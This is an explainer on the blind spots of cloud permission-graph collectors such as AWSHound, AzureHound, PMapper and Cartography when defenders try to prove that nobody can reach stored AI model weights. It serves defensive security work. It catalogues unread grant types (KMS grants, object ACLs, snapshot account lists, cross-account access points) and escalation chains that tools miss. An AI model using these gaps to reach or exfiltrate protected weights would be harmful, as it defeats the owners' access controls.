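# What API-based collectors miss when they map cloud permissions

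## When does a missing path in a permission graph mean no access?

Companies that rent computers and storage from a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, control access through policies, which are documents that set out who may do what to which resource. A large company can have thousands of policies, written by different teams across dozens of accounts. A collector is a program that reads this configuration through the provider's programming interfaces (APIs) and turns it into a permission graph. The graph's nodes are identities and resources. An edge from one node to another means that the first, an identity or a machine, can read the second, change it, or act with its permissions. A chain of edges is a path.

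Security teams search the graph for paths that an intruder could follow, so that they can close them. They also draw conclusions from searches that find no path. For example, an AI developer may want to show that nobody outside a small group can reach its model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. The developer could argue that no such path exists because the graph doesn't show one. A path found in the graph is real if its own edges are real, but concluding that there is no path requires the graph to contain every edge that could have formed one.

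### How a cloud provider decides on a request

A principal is an identity that can make requests: a user, a service account, a machine's managed identity or a role. A role is an identity that people or programs take on temporarily, using its permissions instead of their own. AWS calls this assuming the role.

*AWSHound* (2026), in which the security company SpecterOps describes its new AWS collector, lists four things that determine whether a request succeeds: the principal, the action, the resource and the context, such as the network address the request comes from. A change in any of the four can cause AWS to deny a request it would otherwise allow.

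The provider combines several policies to decide whether to allow a request. An identity policy attaches to a principal and says what that principal may do. A resource-based policy attaches to a resource, such as a bucket (a container for stored files), and says who may use it. Both kinds can grant access, whereas a ceiling policy can only limit it. AWS has three ceilings that matter for stored weights. Permissions boundaries cap what identity policies can give to one user or role, service control policies (SCPs) cap what users and roles in whole accounts can do, and resource control policies (RCPs) cap what anyone can do to the resources in those accounts. AWS recognises nine policy types, and an explicit deny in an applicable policy overrides an allow elsewhere. If the principal and resource belong to different accounts, policies on both sides normally have to grant access.

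In Azure, by contrast, an administrator assigns a role (a list of permitted actions) to a principal at some scope, and everything beneath that scope inherits the assignment. According to SpecterOps' *Keeping a Short Leash* (2026), a study of the permissions that the company's Azure collector needs, the widest scope is the Tenant Root Management Group, which sits above all the customer's subscriptions.

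Both providers also separate the control plane, the APIs that create, configure and describe resources, from the data plane, where customers read and write the contents. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classes creating a bucket as a control-plane action and fetching a file from it as a data-plane action. The two planes require different permissions. Microsoft, for example, requires one set for managing a storage account and another for reading the data inside it. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* warns that management controls may not apply to data operations. For example, a lock that stops users from deleting a database does not stop them from deleting its records. Collectors do nearly all their reading on the control plane, but a thief who wants the weights needs only data-plane access.

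### A path that no single policy reveals

The example estate from here on belongs to a fictional AI developer. The company has three AWS accounts in one organization, the grouping to which it attaches its SCPs and RCPs. The training account runs a GPU cluster with a shared file system, where jobs save copies of the weights during training. The weights account keeps the finished weights in an encrypted bucket, along with the encryption key. The tooling account runs the build servers and the collector, which has a read-only role in the other two accounts. The evaluation team keeps another copy of the weights in an Azure storage account, and the company uses a separate identity to collect from Azure. A weight store is any place that holds a copy of the weights, so this company has at least three.

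Suppose the graph contains this path of four nodes:

build server → build role → release role → weights bucket

The build server runs with the permissions of the build role. The build role is allowed to assume the release role, which belongs to the weights account. The release role is allowed to read the bucket and decrypt its contents.

Someone who reviews the policies one at a time will find each of them reasonable. The build role's identity policy allows it to assume the release role and does not mention weights. The release role's trust policy, the resource-based policy that controls who may assume it, names the build role because the release process needs that. The release role's own policy lets it read the bucket, as its job requires, and the bucket policy names only the release role. None of these policies states that whoever can run code on the build server can read the weights. SpecterOps'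 researchers report that in most of the real AWS paths they have worked on, no single hop is interesting, and that this is exactly why such a path "tends to survive a policy review".

The 2019 breach of the bank Capital One followed the same pattern. According to the reconstruction in *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023), the attacker used an overly permissive role on a virtual server to assume another role that had access to the stored data. The breach exposed the records of more than 100 million customers.

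### From API reads to a graph

A collector works in three steps, and the first is to list and describe what exists in the cloud environment. SpecterOps restricts its AWS collector to list, get and describe calls, and one such call returns every user, group and role in an account along with their policies. The Azure collector sends requests to 34 addresses, half on the identity API and half on the infrastructure API. This step produces an inventory and a set of policy documents.

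The collector then evaluates the policies by expanding wildcards into named actions, combining each principal's allows, removing whatever a ceiling or a deny takes away, and checking the resource's own policy where the service has one. AWS offers a simulator that uses AWS's own logic, but it takes one action and one principal per call, which is impractical for an organization with tens of thousands of principals. Collectors therefore implement their own version of the rules. *Tool Release* (Steringer, 2021) describes the same choice for PMapper, an older AWS tool that simulates policies on the analyst's machine without calling the provider.

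An evaluator working offline can't tell whether some policy conditions are met. For example, a policy may allow an action only from a certain network address, but there is no address to check until somebody makes a request. The evaluator therefore needs a third value, unknown, and its designers must decide whether an unknown becomes an edge in the graph.

Last, the collector draws an edge wherever the evaluation returned an allow, and a search program looks for chains of edges. Hu and Khurshid define this search precisely. Each entity e starts with a set of permissions A(e). If a link from e₁ to e₂ is open, because e₂ is a member of group e₁ or has assumed role e₁, then e₂'s set grows to A(e₁) ∪ A(e₂), and this repeats until no set changes. The intruder's entity u may then use any permission it holds to open another link, and permissions spread again. A path to a target permission exists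 if some sequence of these moves puts the target into A(u).

If the search tries every sequence without reaching the target, this proves only that no path exists within the sets and links the collector supplied.

An empty search result is doubtful mainly because the graph may not contain the right nodes and edges. The search itself seems fast enough in practice, even though no known method is fast in every case. *CloudLens* (2024), one of several attempts to treat the search as a planning problem, proves that finding attack paths is NP-hard in its model. But Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, found multi-step attacks across tens of accounts in under a minute, and SpecterOps processed an organization of more than 500 accounts into a graph of about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges in roughly 15 minutes.

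### Five premises

To get from "the graph shows no path" to "there is no access", a defender has to assume all of the following.

1. Every weight store is a node. A search cannot end at a copy that nobody listed. In the example estate the bucket is an obvious target, the cluster's file system less so, and a disk snapshot of either the cluster or an evaluation machine is easy to forget. Even the bucket can drop out: SpecterOps ships its AWS collector with the part that reads buckets switched off, because it is usually the most expensive part to run.

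2. Every grant can be read, and the collector reads it. Grants can sit in a bucket's policy or a key's policy, or inside the data service. They can also take the form of a bearer credential, a key, token or signed link that gives access to whoever holds it. Some collectors leave grants out on purpose. Cartography's *Permissions Mapping*, part of the manual for an open-source inventory tool, calls mapping all permissions "infeasible both to calculate and store", so the tool draws only the permission relationships that a configuration file names.

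3. The collector sees every account and every field. In the example estate this covers three AWS accounts and an Azure tenant, with a different identity and different permissions for each provider.

4. The collector evaluates permissions as the provider does. It works from a copy of the rules, and the copy can be wrong or incomplete.

5. The reads describe one moment, and that moment still holds. A collector reads an estate over a period, during which people go on changing it. AWS's *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale* treats two complications as routine: new roles and policies take time to spread through AWS's systems, and monitoring tools have to stay within limits on API calls.

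The premises are independent, and if any one of them fails, a missing path may not mean there is no access. For example, a collector with perfect rules still misses the evaluation copy if it has no access to the Azure subscription.

Researchers have tested the evaluation premise, at least for privilege escalation, where a principal uses permissions it has to gain permissions that nobody meant it to have. Hu, Khurshid and their co-authors gave three tools full access to AWS configurations that each contained an escalation. On 500 synthetic configurations, PMapper missed 12% of the escalations, Pacu 20% and Cloudsplaining 26%. On a public set of 31 small cases, they missed 29%, 32% and 39%, respectively. All three tools missed both real enterprise cases, whose paths had five or more steps.

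These misses occurred because the tools lacked rules for turning certain permissions into edges. Every tool had the complete configuration, so unread policies and unseen accounts were not the cause. PMapper, for example, tracks how users and roles can authenticate as one another, and the study found that it did not cover three of the five kinds of escalation, including running code under another identity. The percentages deserve some caution because a language model wrote the synthetic cases, though people checked each one, and the researchers built the benchmark alongside their own detector, which missed nothing. There were also only two real cases, which is too few to calculate a meaningful rate.

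Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) catalogued 65 ways to escalate privileges in AWS and found 27 (42%) that none of the open-source tools it evaluated could detect. The gap may have narrowed since SpecterOps published its AWS collector eight months later, but AWS keeps adding services that bring new escalations. If the build role in the example estate held the permissions for one of those 27 escalations, a defender could have run every tool in the comparison and still seen no edge for it.

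### Missing edges, false edges and silence

A permission graph has a missing edge when it omits access that exists in the cloud, and a false edge when it shows access that the provider would refuse.

A collector that reads only identity policies draws a false edge when a permissions boundary blocks the access those policies grant. SpecterOps describes a deployment role whose identity policy lets it create a function (a small program that the provider runs on demand) and pass that function a more powerful role. On its own, this policy would allow privilege escalation. But the role also has a permissions boundary that does not list the permission to pass roles, so AWS would refuse the request even without an explicit deny.

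The same collector currently handles encryption keys only within one account. If the policy of the key in the weights account names a role in the training account, for example, the graph shows no edge from the role to the key. An analyst who sees that the training role can read the encrypted bucket but has no edge to the key may conclude that the role cannot decrypt the weights. To determine whether it can, the analyst would need to read both the key policy and the training role's identity policy.

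Of the two errors, only a missing edge can make an empty search result wrong. A false edge sends someone to investigate a path that leads nowhere, and enough false edges will make the real paths hard to find. Anyone who wants to treat an empty result as evidence of no access should therefore prefer a collector that draws too many edges rather than too few. SpecterOps mostly takes this approach for AWS. When a condition is unknown, the evaluator keeps an allow that depends on it but drops a deny. It does the opposite for encryption keys, where it treats a key policy that the collector could not fetch as granting no access.

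How much harm a gap does also depends on whether the operator finds out about it. A reported gap is one that the collector records in its log or output. If SpecterOps' Azure collector lacks a permission for one of its identity reads, the provider refuses the call and the collector logs an error. When the AWS collector fails to access one of an organization's accounts, it logs the failure and moves on to the next. In both cases, the operator can see what to fix and what the graph doesn't cover until then.

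Azure can return a success code while omitting properties that the collector's permissions do not cover, so a log without errors does not prove that the data is complete. To check for such omissions, SpecterOps ran its collector under a broad set of permissions and under a narrow one, and the outputs matched. This is good evidence that the narrow set loses nothing relative to the broad one, but the comparison cannot detect anything that both runs missed.

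Gaps caused by the scope of the collector's role are even harder to notice. SpecterOps warns that resources outside that scope "may be absent rather than logged", because the collector cannot list resources it has no permission to read. Suppose an administrator in the example estate assigned the role only on the production subscriptions, and the evaluation team works in a different subscription. The storage account with the evaluation copy would be missing from the graph, with no error in the log. A search for paths to that copy would return nothing, just as it would if nobody could reach it. Comparing the subscriptions in the graph with those on the company's Azure bill would reveal the omission.

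## What Cartography, PMapper, AzureHound and AWSHound read

Even with full access to every account, a collector reads only the kinds of resource that its developers wrote requests for. A search finds a weight store only if the tool requests it, draws it as a node, draws edges to it from the principals that can read it, and follows those edges when it looks for paths. Cartography, PMapper, AzureHound and AWSHound each miss some weight stores, though at different steps.

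Much of the loss comes from the tools' purpose. SpecterOps built AWSHound to work out where intruders could end up, given the access they already have. A bucket of weights is of little interest to an intruder who wants to keep moving, because reading a file gives them no new role or machine to act from, but someone defending the weights cares mostly about who can read that bucket.

### Stores that the operator has to name

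Cartography copies descriptions of a company's resources into a graph database. SpecterOps, which makes a competing product, says Cartography covers more than 30 platforms. Cartography's permission edges cover only the combinations listed in its configuration file.

Each entry in the file lists a type of resource, one or more permissions, and a name for the edge. One example in Cartography's manual pairs buckets with the permission to fetch an object and names the edge CAN_READ. When a principal's policies grant that permission on a bucket, Cartography draws a CAN_READ edge from the principal to the bucket. If an entry lists several permissions, Cartography draws the edge when the principal has any one of them.

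The default file includes read access to S3, AWS's bucket service, so Cartography draws the edge from the example estate's release role to the weights bucket without extra work. The operator has to check whether the file has entries for the encryption key, the cluster's file system and disk snapshots, and write any that are missing. An entry has no effect for a type of store that Cartography doesn't inventory, because there are no nodes to connect.

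A resource without an entry appears in the graph with no principal able to use it, much like a well-protected resource. The release role decrypts with the weights key at every release, so a graph in which nobody can use that key is plainly incomplete. The same mistake is harder to spot for a snapshot that nobody has touched for a year, because there is no recent use to check the graph against.

SpecterOps also says that Cartography records relationships without working out whether the permissions authorize the action. SpecterOps is a competitor, but its claim fits Cartography's manual, which describes matching a principal's policies against a resource and does not mention ceiling policies. Ignoring ceiling policies produces false edges but cannot hide a path.

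According to *Releases*, NCC Group's version history for its tool PMapper (Principal Mapper), the nodes are users and roles, and the edges record which of them can get access to which others. PMapper has no nodes for stored data, so a search can reach the release role but not the bucket that the role reads. To cover that last step, an analyst can use PMapper's policy evaluator to check whether a given principal can perform a given action on a given resource. Since version 1.1.0, the evaluator has accounted for resource-based policies, permissions boundaries and SCPs.

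PMapper's results for weights therefore depend on the analyst's own list of weight stores. If nobody remembers to query the snapshot, PMapper cannot flag it.

The newest PMapper version that NCC Group lists is 1.1.5, and none of the release notes mentions RCPs, which AWS introduced in November 2024. Ignoring an RCP, like ignoring any other policy that limits permissions, produces only false edges. It is more worrying that, if the last release predates RCPs, as the notes suggest, PMapper also has no rules for the privilege escalations that newer AWS services make possible.

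A PMapper graph built with an old version can omit access that a newer version would find. Version 1.1.1 fixed a bug that left group policies out of the simulation, and version 1.1.3 fixed one that hid access through existing AWS Lambda functions. NCC Group therefore recommends building new graphs after each update.

### Storage accounts that BloodHound does not draw

AzureHound only collects data. It passes that data to BloodHound, SpecterOps' program for storing and searching permission graphs, and a resource that AzureHound collects can still be missing from BloodHound's graph.

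In June 2026 SpecterOps catalogued every request that AzureHound makes. AzureHound reads identity data from Microsoft Graph, which covers Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and infrastructure data from Azure Resource Manager.

| API | Subject | What AzureHound requests | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph | Organization, people and devices | The organization, users, devices, device owners | 4 |
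| Microsoft Graph | Groups | Groups, their owners, their members | 3 |
| Microsoft Graph | Applications | Applications and the service principals they run as, the owners of both, federated credentials, application role assignments | 6 |
| Microsoft Graph | Entra roles | Definitions, active assignments, eligible assignments, activation policies | 4 |
| Resource Manager | Hierarchy | Tenants, subscriptions, resource groups, management groups, management group descendants | 5 |
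| Resource Manager | Things that run code | Virtual machines, scale sets, Kubernetes clusters, function apps, web apps, logic apps, automation accounts | 7 |
| Resource Manager | Things that store data | Storage accounts, blob containers, key vaults, container registries | 4 |
| Resource Manager | Permissions | Role assignments | 1 |

An AI coding tool made the first pass through the source code, so the list could be incomplete. SpecterOps' comparison of narrow and broad permissions makes this less likely, because a request missing from the list would probably have failed under the narrow set.

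A blob container is Azure's equivalent of a bucket, and a storage account holds one or more. Both are on the list, so AzureHound contains the code to request the evaluation team's copy of the weights, but the copy does not appear in the graph. SpecterOps documents 21 Azure node types for BloodHound, including key vaults and container registries, but none for storage accounts or blob containers, and no documented Azure edge concerns storage. In the example estate, BloodHound would show the evaluation team's members, their subscription and the resource group (a folder for related resources) that holds the storage account, but not the account itself.

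A default AzureHound run may not output storage accounts. SpecterOps' *AzureHound Data Collection and Permissions*, the official description of what the tool collects, lists virtual machines, key vaults, registries and several other resources, but not storage. SpecterOps' *azurehound flags* warns that a command covering a whole group of resources may not emit every option in that group. A defender can check by searching the collector's raw output for the storage account's name. If the name is there, the data reached BloodHound but went no further.

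The gap is old. In *Introducing BloodHound 4.3*, Robbins (2023) announced support for seven more Azure services. He credited an outside contributor whose code also covered storage accounts, and said that storage would follow in a future update. The seven additions were useful for tracing an intruder's next move because each service can carry a managed identity, and an intruder who takes over the service may be able to act as that identity.

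Three years later, the list of node types still did not include storage accounts. AzureHound has had four releases since the start of June 2026, the latest on 8 September, and SpecterOps' *Release Summary* mentions no new Azure resource types in any of them.

Until BloodHound has a storage node, the nearest substitute is the resource group. A search for paths to the evaluation team's resource group finds principals who can manage its contents through roles such as Owner and Contributor. It misses principals who can only read blobs, because BloodHound's documented edges include none for the roles that grant read access. A research assistant whose only Azure permission is read access to the evaluation container would therefore have no path in the graph to any node that represents the weights.

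### Azure permission records with no matching request

Only one of AzureHound's 17 infrastructure requests concerns permissions. It retrieves role assignments at every level, from management groups down to single resources. An assignment identifies the role, but the permissions the role grants are in a separate record, the role definition.

AzureHound requests definitions for Entra roles but not for Azure's infrastructure roles. This matters little for Microsoft's built-in roles, since Contributor, for example, permits the same actions at every company and BloodHound can interpret it without requesting the definition. But customers can also write their own roles. If the evaluation team created a role called "Benchmark Runner" that includes permission to read blobs, AzureHound would record that a contractor holds the role, but its output wouldn't show that the contractor can read the weights.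 Reading the definition of each custom role in the subscription would reveal this.

Eligible roles leave a similar gap. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets an administrator make someone eligible for a role, which the person activates when they need it. AzureHound reads eligibility for Entra roles, which BloodHound draws as an edge, but it doesn't request eligibility for infrastructure roles. If an engineer is eligible for a role that can read the evaluation container but hasn't activated it when the collector runs, the output contains no assignment for that role. A separate read of the eligible assignments on the storage account and everything above it would find the engineer.

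AzureHound also does not request Azure's deny assignments, which block actions that a role would otherwise permit, and this produces false edges. SpecterOps accepts some overstatement of this kind, noting that the Contributor role grants almost every privilege an intruder could abuse and that AzureHound does not collect the exceptions. For a defender trying to prove that nobody has access, the custom and eligible roles are therefore the ones to check first.

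### AWSHound edges that a path search does not follow

SpecterOps released AWSHound in August 2026. It also feeds BloodHound, and it draws many of the things that AzureHound leaves out. It has nine collectors, one each for:

- identities and their policies (IAM)
- the organization, with its SCPs and RCPs
- buckets (S3)
- encryption keys (KMS)
- virtual servers (EC2)
- the service for running commands on servers and storing settings (SSM)
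- functions (Lambda)
- deployment templates (CloudFormation)
- Kubernetes clusters (EKS)

All of them run by default except the bucket collector, which a defender of stored weights has to switch on.

Once turned on, it reads each bucket's policy, access list and public-access settings, along with up to 1,000 of the objects inside, a limit fixed in the code. A training run can easily leave more files than that, because developers often split large models across many files and save them repeatedly. An analyst who searches for a particular weights file may get no result because the collector stopped before reaching it. The limit doesn't affect the bucket's own node, so it is safer to search for the bucket.

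The other collectors omit details that matter in the example estate. The server collector creates a node for each machine and records the IDs of its attached disks, but the disks and their snapshots have no nodes. The Kubernetes collector reads AWS's description of a cluster but never connects to the cluster itself, so it misses the jobs running there and any secrets they use. The identity collector skips assignments in IAM Identity Center, through which a company can give its employees access to AWS accounts, so the graph can include a role without showing which employees can use it through Identity Center.

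A path search may not reach a node even when the graph contains it and the right edges. AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, but BloodHound's path search follows only 36 of them. The other 120 stay in the graph for direct queries. SpecterOps chose the 36 based on whether moving along an edge would help an intruder.

Some of the exclusions don't make the search miss any usable paths. For example, a principal named in a role's trust policy also needs permission from its own policies to assume the role. AWSHound draws one edge for the trust and another when both conditions hold, and the search follows only the second.

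Excluding encryption keys from path searches is more serious. SpecterOps left out every key edge because decrypting yields "data, not a new position in the graph". In the company's demonstration organization, one role in the production account can read a stored secret and decrypt with a key. The graph shows both abilities as edges, but a path search follows neither.

If a defender of the example estate searches BloodHound for a path from the build server to the weights key, the search finds none, although the graph contains an edge showing that the release role can decrypt with that key. SpecterOps' reasoning would also apply to reading a bucket, so the defender should look up the bucket-reading edge in AWSHound's edge reference before trusting a search that ends at the bucket. Since a release in October 2026, BloodHound has shown the edges that path search ignores as dashed lines, which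 helps the defender spot them.

The defender can get a reliable answer in two steps. A direct query first lists every principal with an edge for reading the bucket or decrypting with the key. A path search then looks for routes to each of those principals. In the example estate, the query returns the release role, and the search finds the route to it from the build server through the build role.

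A search for paths to the bucket itself could give a partial answer, which is harder to recognise as wrong than an empty one. AWSHound combines certain sets of permissions into a single edge showing that a principal can become administrator of an account. The path search can then continue from the account to the resources it contains. If the edges for reading a bucket are among those the search ignores, it would report people who can take over the whole weights account but leave out the release role, which can only read the weights.

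SpecterOps is prioritizing new collectors for Bedrock (AWS's service for hosted AI models), ECR (its container registry), ECS (which runs containers) and CodeBuild (which builds software) because in each, a role attaches to something that runs code. The company used the same criterion when it added seven services to BloodHound in 2023. Snapshots and shared file systems do not meet it.

### Weight stores by tool

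Neither of SpecterOps' graphs has nodes for snapshots, shared file systems or machine-learning registries (catalogues where teams keep versions of their models). In the example estate, the training cluster's file system is the most pressing omission, because jobs save weights there before anyone copies them to the bucket.

The servers that mount the file system can stand in for it. AWSHound creates a node for each server and an edge from any principal that can run commands on it, so a search for paths to those servers will find many of the people who could read the files. It won't find someone who can mount the file system on a different machine. No server can stand in for a snapshot in this way, because a snapshot can outlast the server it came from. The defender has to list the snapshots in every AWS account and Azure subscription and compare that list with the company's record of where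 weights have been.

The table gives each tool's coverage. For Cartography, coverage means the mapping from AWS principals, and for AzureHound, it means what BloodHound draws from AzureHound's output.

| Weight store | Cartography | PMapper | AzureHound | AWSHound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket or blob container | Read edge by default | No node; the analyst must ask about it by name | AzureHound can request it, but BloodHound has no node for it | Node and access edges, if the operator turns the collector on; at most 1,000 objects per bucket |
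| Encryption key | Edge only if the configuration file has an entry | No node; the analyst must ask about it by name | Node for the key vault, with an edge for reading its keys | Node and edges, but path search does not follow the edges |
| Disk snapshot | Edge only if the configuration file has an entry | No node; the analyst must ask about it by name | No request | No node |
| Shared file system | Edge only if the configuration file has an entry | No node; the analyst must ask about it by name | No request | No collector |
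| Container image | Edge only if the configuration file has an entry | No node; the analyst must ask about it by name | Node for the registry, but no documented edge for downloading images | No collector yet; SpecterOps plans one |
| Machine-learning registry | Edge only if the configuration file has an entry | No node; the analyst must ask about it by name | No request | No collector |

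## Grants recorded outside the identity's own policies

A weight store can appear in the graph with edges missing, because the record that grants access may be stored somewhere the collector doesn't query. Besides the policies on identities and resources, AWS keeps grants in lists attached to keys and snapshots, in a separate sharing service, and in policies that cover a whole account. These are all control-plane records, so a collector can read them without opening any files, but it needs an API that returns them and often needs the name of the resource to make the request.

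In *I lost my mind doing an AWS external access review* (August 2026), Daniel Grzelak described trying to list everyone outside his company who had access to its AWS accounts. He filled a test account with deliberately shared resources, ran AWS's read commands, and compared the output with what he had set up. He had expected the task to take days, but it took a couple of months.

Grzelak works for Plerion, which sells a product for this problem, and his article ends by promoting it, so he has an interest in making the problem look hard. However, he prints many of the commands with their output, so others can rerun them, and AWS's documentation confirms several of the results that matter most for stored weights. He also admits that the product covers only four of his seven groups of sharing mechanisms. Plerion's *Coverage* lists policies, shares and account lists, but not KMS grants, object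 access lists or Lake Formation.

The seven groups differ in what holds the permission:

| Group | What holds the permission | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust policies | A policy on a role | An outside account that may assume a role |
| Resource-based policies | A policy on a resource, or one for a whole account | Bucket, key and container registry policies |
| Resource Access Manager shares | A separate share object | A shared subnet or build project |
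| Account lists | A field on the resource | Disk snapshots and machine images |
| Grants outside AWS's identity service | A permission list that another service keeps | KMS grants, object access lists, Lake Formation |
| Configuration that grants access | A setting that links accounts | An organization-wide backup policy that copies data to another account |
| Credentials and copies | A key, or a copy in someone else's account | An access key given to a vendor |

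Grzelak was looking for outsiders, but many of these records can also give access to principals inside the company. A developer who claims that only the release role can read the weights has to check these records for the company's own roles too.

### Four degrees of readability

Control-plane grants fall into four levels by how easily a collector can read them, which depends on what information it needs and which account it must query from.

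1. **Listable across the account.** One type of request, repeated in each AWS Region (a geographic group of data centres), returns every record of this kind. Resource Access Manager (RAM), a service for sharing resources between accounts, works this way. Grzelak could list the shares his account had made without naming any of the resources in them.

2. **Readable only if you already know the resource.** The request has to name a particular resource. Grzelak gave an outside role the use of an encryption key through a KMS grant. Listing the grants on a key requires the key's ID, and AWS has no request that lists them for all the keys in an account.

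3. **Readable only by the other party.** A KMS grant can name a principal who may cancel it later, and Grzelak named an outside account. One request from that account returned the grant, including the identifier of his key and the name of a role in his account. KMS refused the same request from his own account, where he was a full administrator. AWS's *ListRetirableGrants* confirms that callers may ask only about principals in their own account and that the answer can include grants on other accounts' keys.

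4. **Recorded with no API that reads it.** Grzelak used a bucket's access control list (ACL) to give read permission to everyone with an AWS account, then switched on a setting that makes S3 ignore public ACLs. A second later, S3 returned the ACL without that grant. When he switched the setting off, the grant came back.

The KMS test is a mild example of the third degree, because Grzelak could still have found the grant by checking his keys one at a time. He couldn't request a list of every grant that the outside account may cancel. S3 access points in other accounts are a more serious case, because no read call returns their policies to the bucket's owner.

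AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* confirms the ACL result, explaining that ACL reads return the permissions in force rather than the stored list. A collector is therefore right to draw no edge for a bucket with public access blocked, but it can't show that switching off the setting would reactivate the grant. Grzelak found the original grant only in CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls.

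### Bucket policies, access points and object ACLs

A collector can easily read a bucket's policy once it has listed the buckets, but the policy may not name everyone who can use the bucket. An S3 access point is another endpoint for reaching a bucket, with its own name and policy. AWS's *Configuring IAM policies for using access points* explains that a request through an access point succeeds only if both the access point and the bucket allow it.

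For buckets that don't need direct access, AWS recommends a bucket policy that allows any request arriving through the account's own access points. The policies on those access points then determine who has access. The bucket policy has a wildcard principal and a condition on the access point's owner, but it doesn't name the readers. A collector that ignores the condition draws an edge from everyone to the bucket, and one that discards the statement draws no edge. To find the real readers, the defender has to list the account's access points and read the policy on each.

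A bucket owner can also delegate access decisions to an access point in another account. AWS (2022) introduced this for sharing datasets between teams and partner organizations. The bucket policy shows the other account's number, but the list of readers is in a policy that the other account owns. AWS's *ListAccessPoints* lists access points by the account that owns them, so calling it for the weights account would not return a partner's. AWS's analysis tool doesn't read these policies either, because they are outside the account it is analysing, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access*.

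Until the partner supplies the policy, the safe choice is to draw an edge from the partner's whole account to the bucket. If the other account also belongs to the company, the collector may be able to read the policy itself. In the example estate, the collector has a role in both the weights account and the training account, so it could read an access point in one that leads to a bucket in the other, if its role includes the right permission.

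ACLs are an older way to share S3 data. Grzelak granted an outside account read access through a bucket's ACL, then requested the bucket's policy and found that it had none. The ACLs on individual files matter more for weights, because read permission in a file's ACL lets someone download the file, while read permission in a bucket's ACL only lets them list the files.

No API lists every object whose ACL names an outsider. AWSHound stops at 1,000 objects per bucket, so it cannot check the rest. An S3 Inventory report, a scheduled listing of a bucket's contents, can include each object's ACL as an optional field. The report may still not identify the outsider, because S3 ACLs identify accounts by a long code that no API translates into an account number. The defender can send the code to a suspected partner and ask whether it is theirs.

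Most newer buckets don't need this search, because AWS now creates buckets with ACLs off by default, through a setting named "Bucket owner enforced". Reading that setting is more reliable than reading the ACL, because AWS still answers requests to read ACLs when they are off. If the setting is on, policies control all access and the defender can ignore the ACLs. The longer check is worthwhile for an old bucket that now holds weights.

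In Google Cloud Storage, objects can have their own ACLs if the bucket uses fine-grained access, and a request for the bucket's IAM policy doesn't return those ACLs. The alternative setting, uniform bucket-level access, turns ACLs off, so a defender can read that setting first and check individual objects only if it is disabled.

### Encryption keys and KMS grants

To read a file that S3 encrypts with a KMS key, a principal needs permission on both the bucket and the key. Every KMS key has a key policy that nobody can delete. The default policy gives control to the account that owns the key, so an analyst has to look for differences from the default.

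A KMS grant lets a principal use a key without a change to the key policy. AWS checks grants along with key policies and identity policies when it decides whether to allow use of a key. Each grant covers one key and one grantee, and it can allow access but not deny it. The grantee can belong to another account or organization.

Grzelak saved a copy of a key's policy, created a grant that allowed a role in another account to decrypt with the key, and saved the policy again. The two copies were identical. A collector that read every identity policy and key policy in the account would have missed that role's access to the key.

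AWS's *Viewing grants* confirms that a request for grants has to specify the key. The collector therefore has to list the keys in every Region and then send at least one more request for each key. A key can have up to 50,000 grants and a response contains at most 100, so a key at the limit would take at least 500 requests. A collector that reads only the first page of results will miss grants on any key that has more than 100.

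Most of those grants will probably be routine, because AWS services create them while doing ordinary work. AWS's *Examining grants* gives the example of a server with an encrypted disk, where AWS's infrastructure gets permission to decrypt with the key but a constraint limits it to that disk. In another sample, a grant lets a different AWS account encrypt, which wouldn't let it read anything. A collector therefore needs the operations and constraints as well as the grantee, or it will draw false edges. It also has to check two fields for the grantee, because some grants to AWS services list it in a separate field.

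The permission to create grants should have its own edge in the graph. Anyone who has this permission through a policy can grant operations they can't perform themselves, unless a condition in the policy prevents it. AWS compares this permission to the permission to set the key policy. If the build role in the example estate could create grants on the weights key but not decrypt with it, the role would look harmless in a graph that recorded only decryption rights.

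### Account lists on snapshots and machine images

AWS stores a disk snapshot's sharing settings as a list of account numbers in a field on the snapshot, which has no resource-based policy. Machine images, the templates from which AWS starts servers, have a similar list. A snapshot of a disk in the training cluster might contain weights, and an image might contain weights that someone installed on a server before making the image from it.

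The owner has to read each image's list separately. Another request returns the images that a given account can use, but Grzelak points out that it omits images shared with a whole organization or a group of accounts within one. An owner who used it to check a partner's access would miss any images the partner can use only through its organization.

If an image's sharing list includes both an account and its organization, removing the account's entry doesn't end the account's access. An organization entry also doesn't prove that the sharing is internal, because EC2 accepted an organization ID that had no connection with Grzelak's company. The defender should compare each organization ID with the company's own.

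If the snapshot is encrypted, an account on the list also needs permission to use the key. Grzelak found that AWS refuses to share snapshots encrypted with its default disk key. It shares snapshots encrypted with a customer's own key, but doesn't warn if the recipient can't use that key. A collector that reads only the sharing list would then draw an edge for access the recipient doesn't have. An analyst who reads the list and the key policy, but not the key's grants, may make the opposite error and dismiss a share that works, which is more dangerous for stored weights.

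A clean list also covers only the snapshots that exist today. AWS's lifecycle service can take snapshots on a schedule and share each one automatically, so the defender should read that service's policies too. An outside account that has already copied a snapshot keeps the copy after the owner removes the account from the list.

### Shares and policies kept above the resource

AWS Resource Access Manager (RAM) keeps the permission in a separate object, the share, which lists resources and the principals that may use them. For some resource types, a request for the resource's own settings returns the same response before and after someone shares the resource.

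RAM can't share buckets or KMS keys, so a share cannot expose the weights bucket directly. It can share build projects, subnets (sections of a private network) and several kinds of object in SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service. AWS's default permission for a shared subnet allows 57 actions, including starting servers in the subnet. If the example estate's training account shared the cluster's subnet with a partner, the partner could run a server on the same network as the file system where jobs save weights. The file system's own rules might block the connection, but someone reading a graph built without RAM wouldn't know to check them.

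To map RAM sharing completely, a collector has to make six kinds of request in every Region, partly because a share lists its resources and principals but not the actions it allows, which are in a separate permission object. The collector also has to check the status of each entry, because access exists only when both the resource and the principal are active in the share. An outside account normally has to accept an invitation before it gets access.

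One of RAM's more convenient requests returns wrong results for individual roles. When Grzelak asked which resources he had shared with a nonexistent role in a real account, RAM ignored the role's name and returned the same 49 resources as for the account, including six that he had shared with only one user. A collector that relied on this request would draw false edges, but the list of principals on each share gives the exact names.

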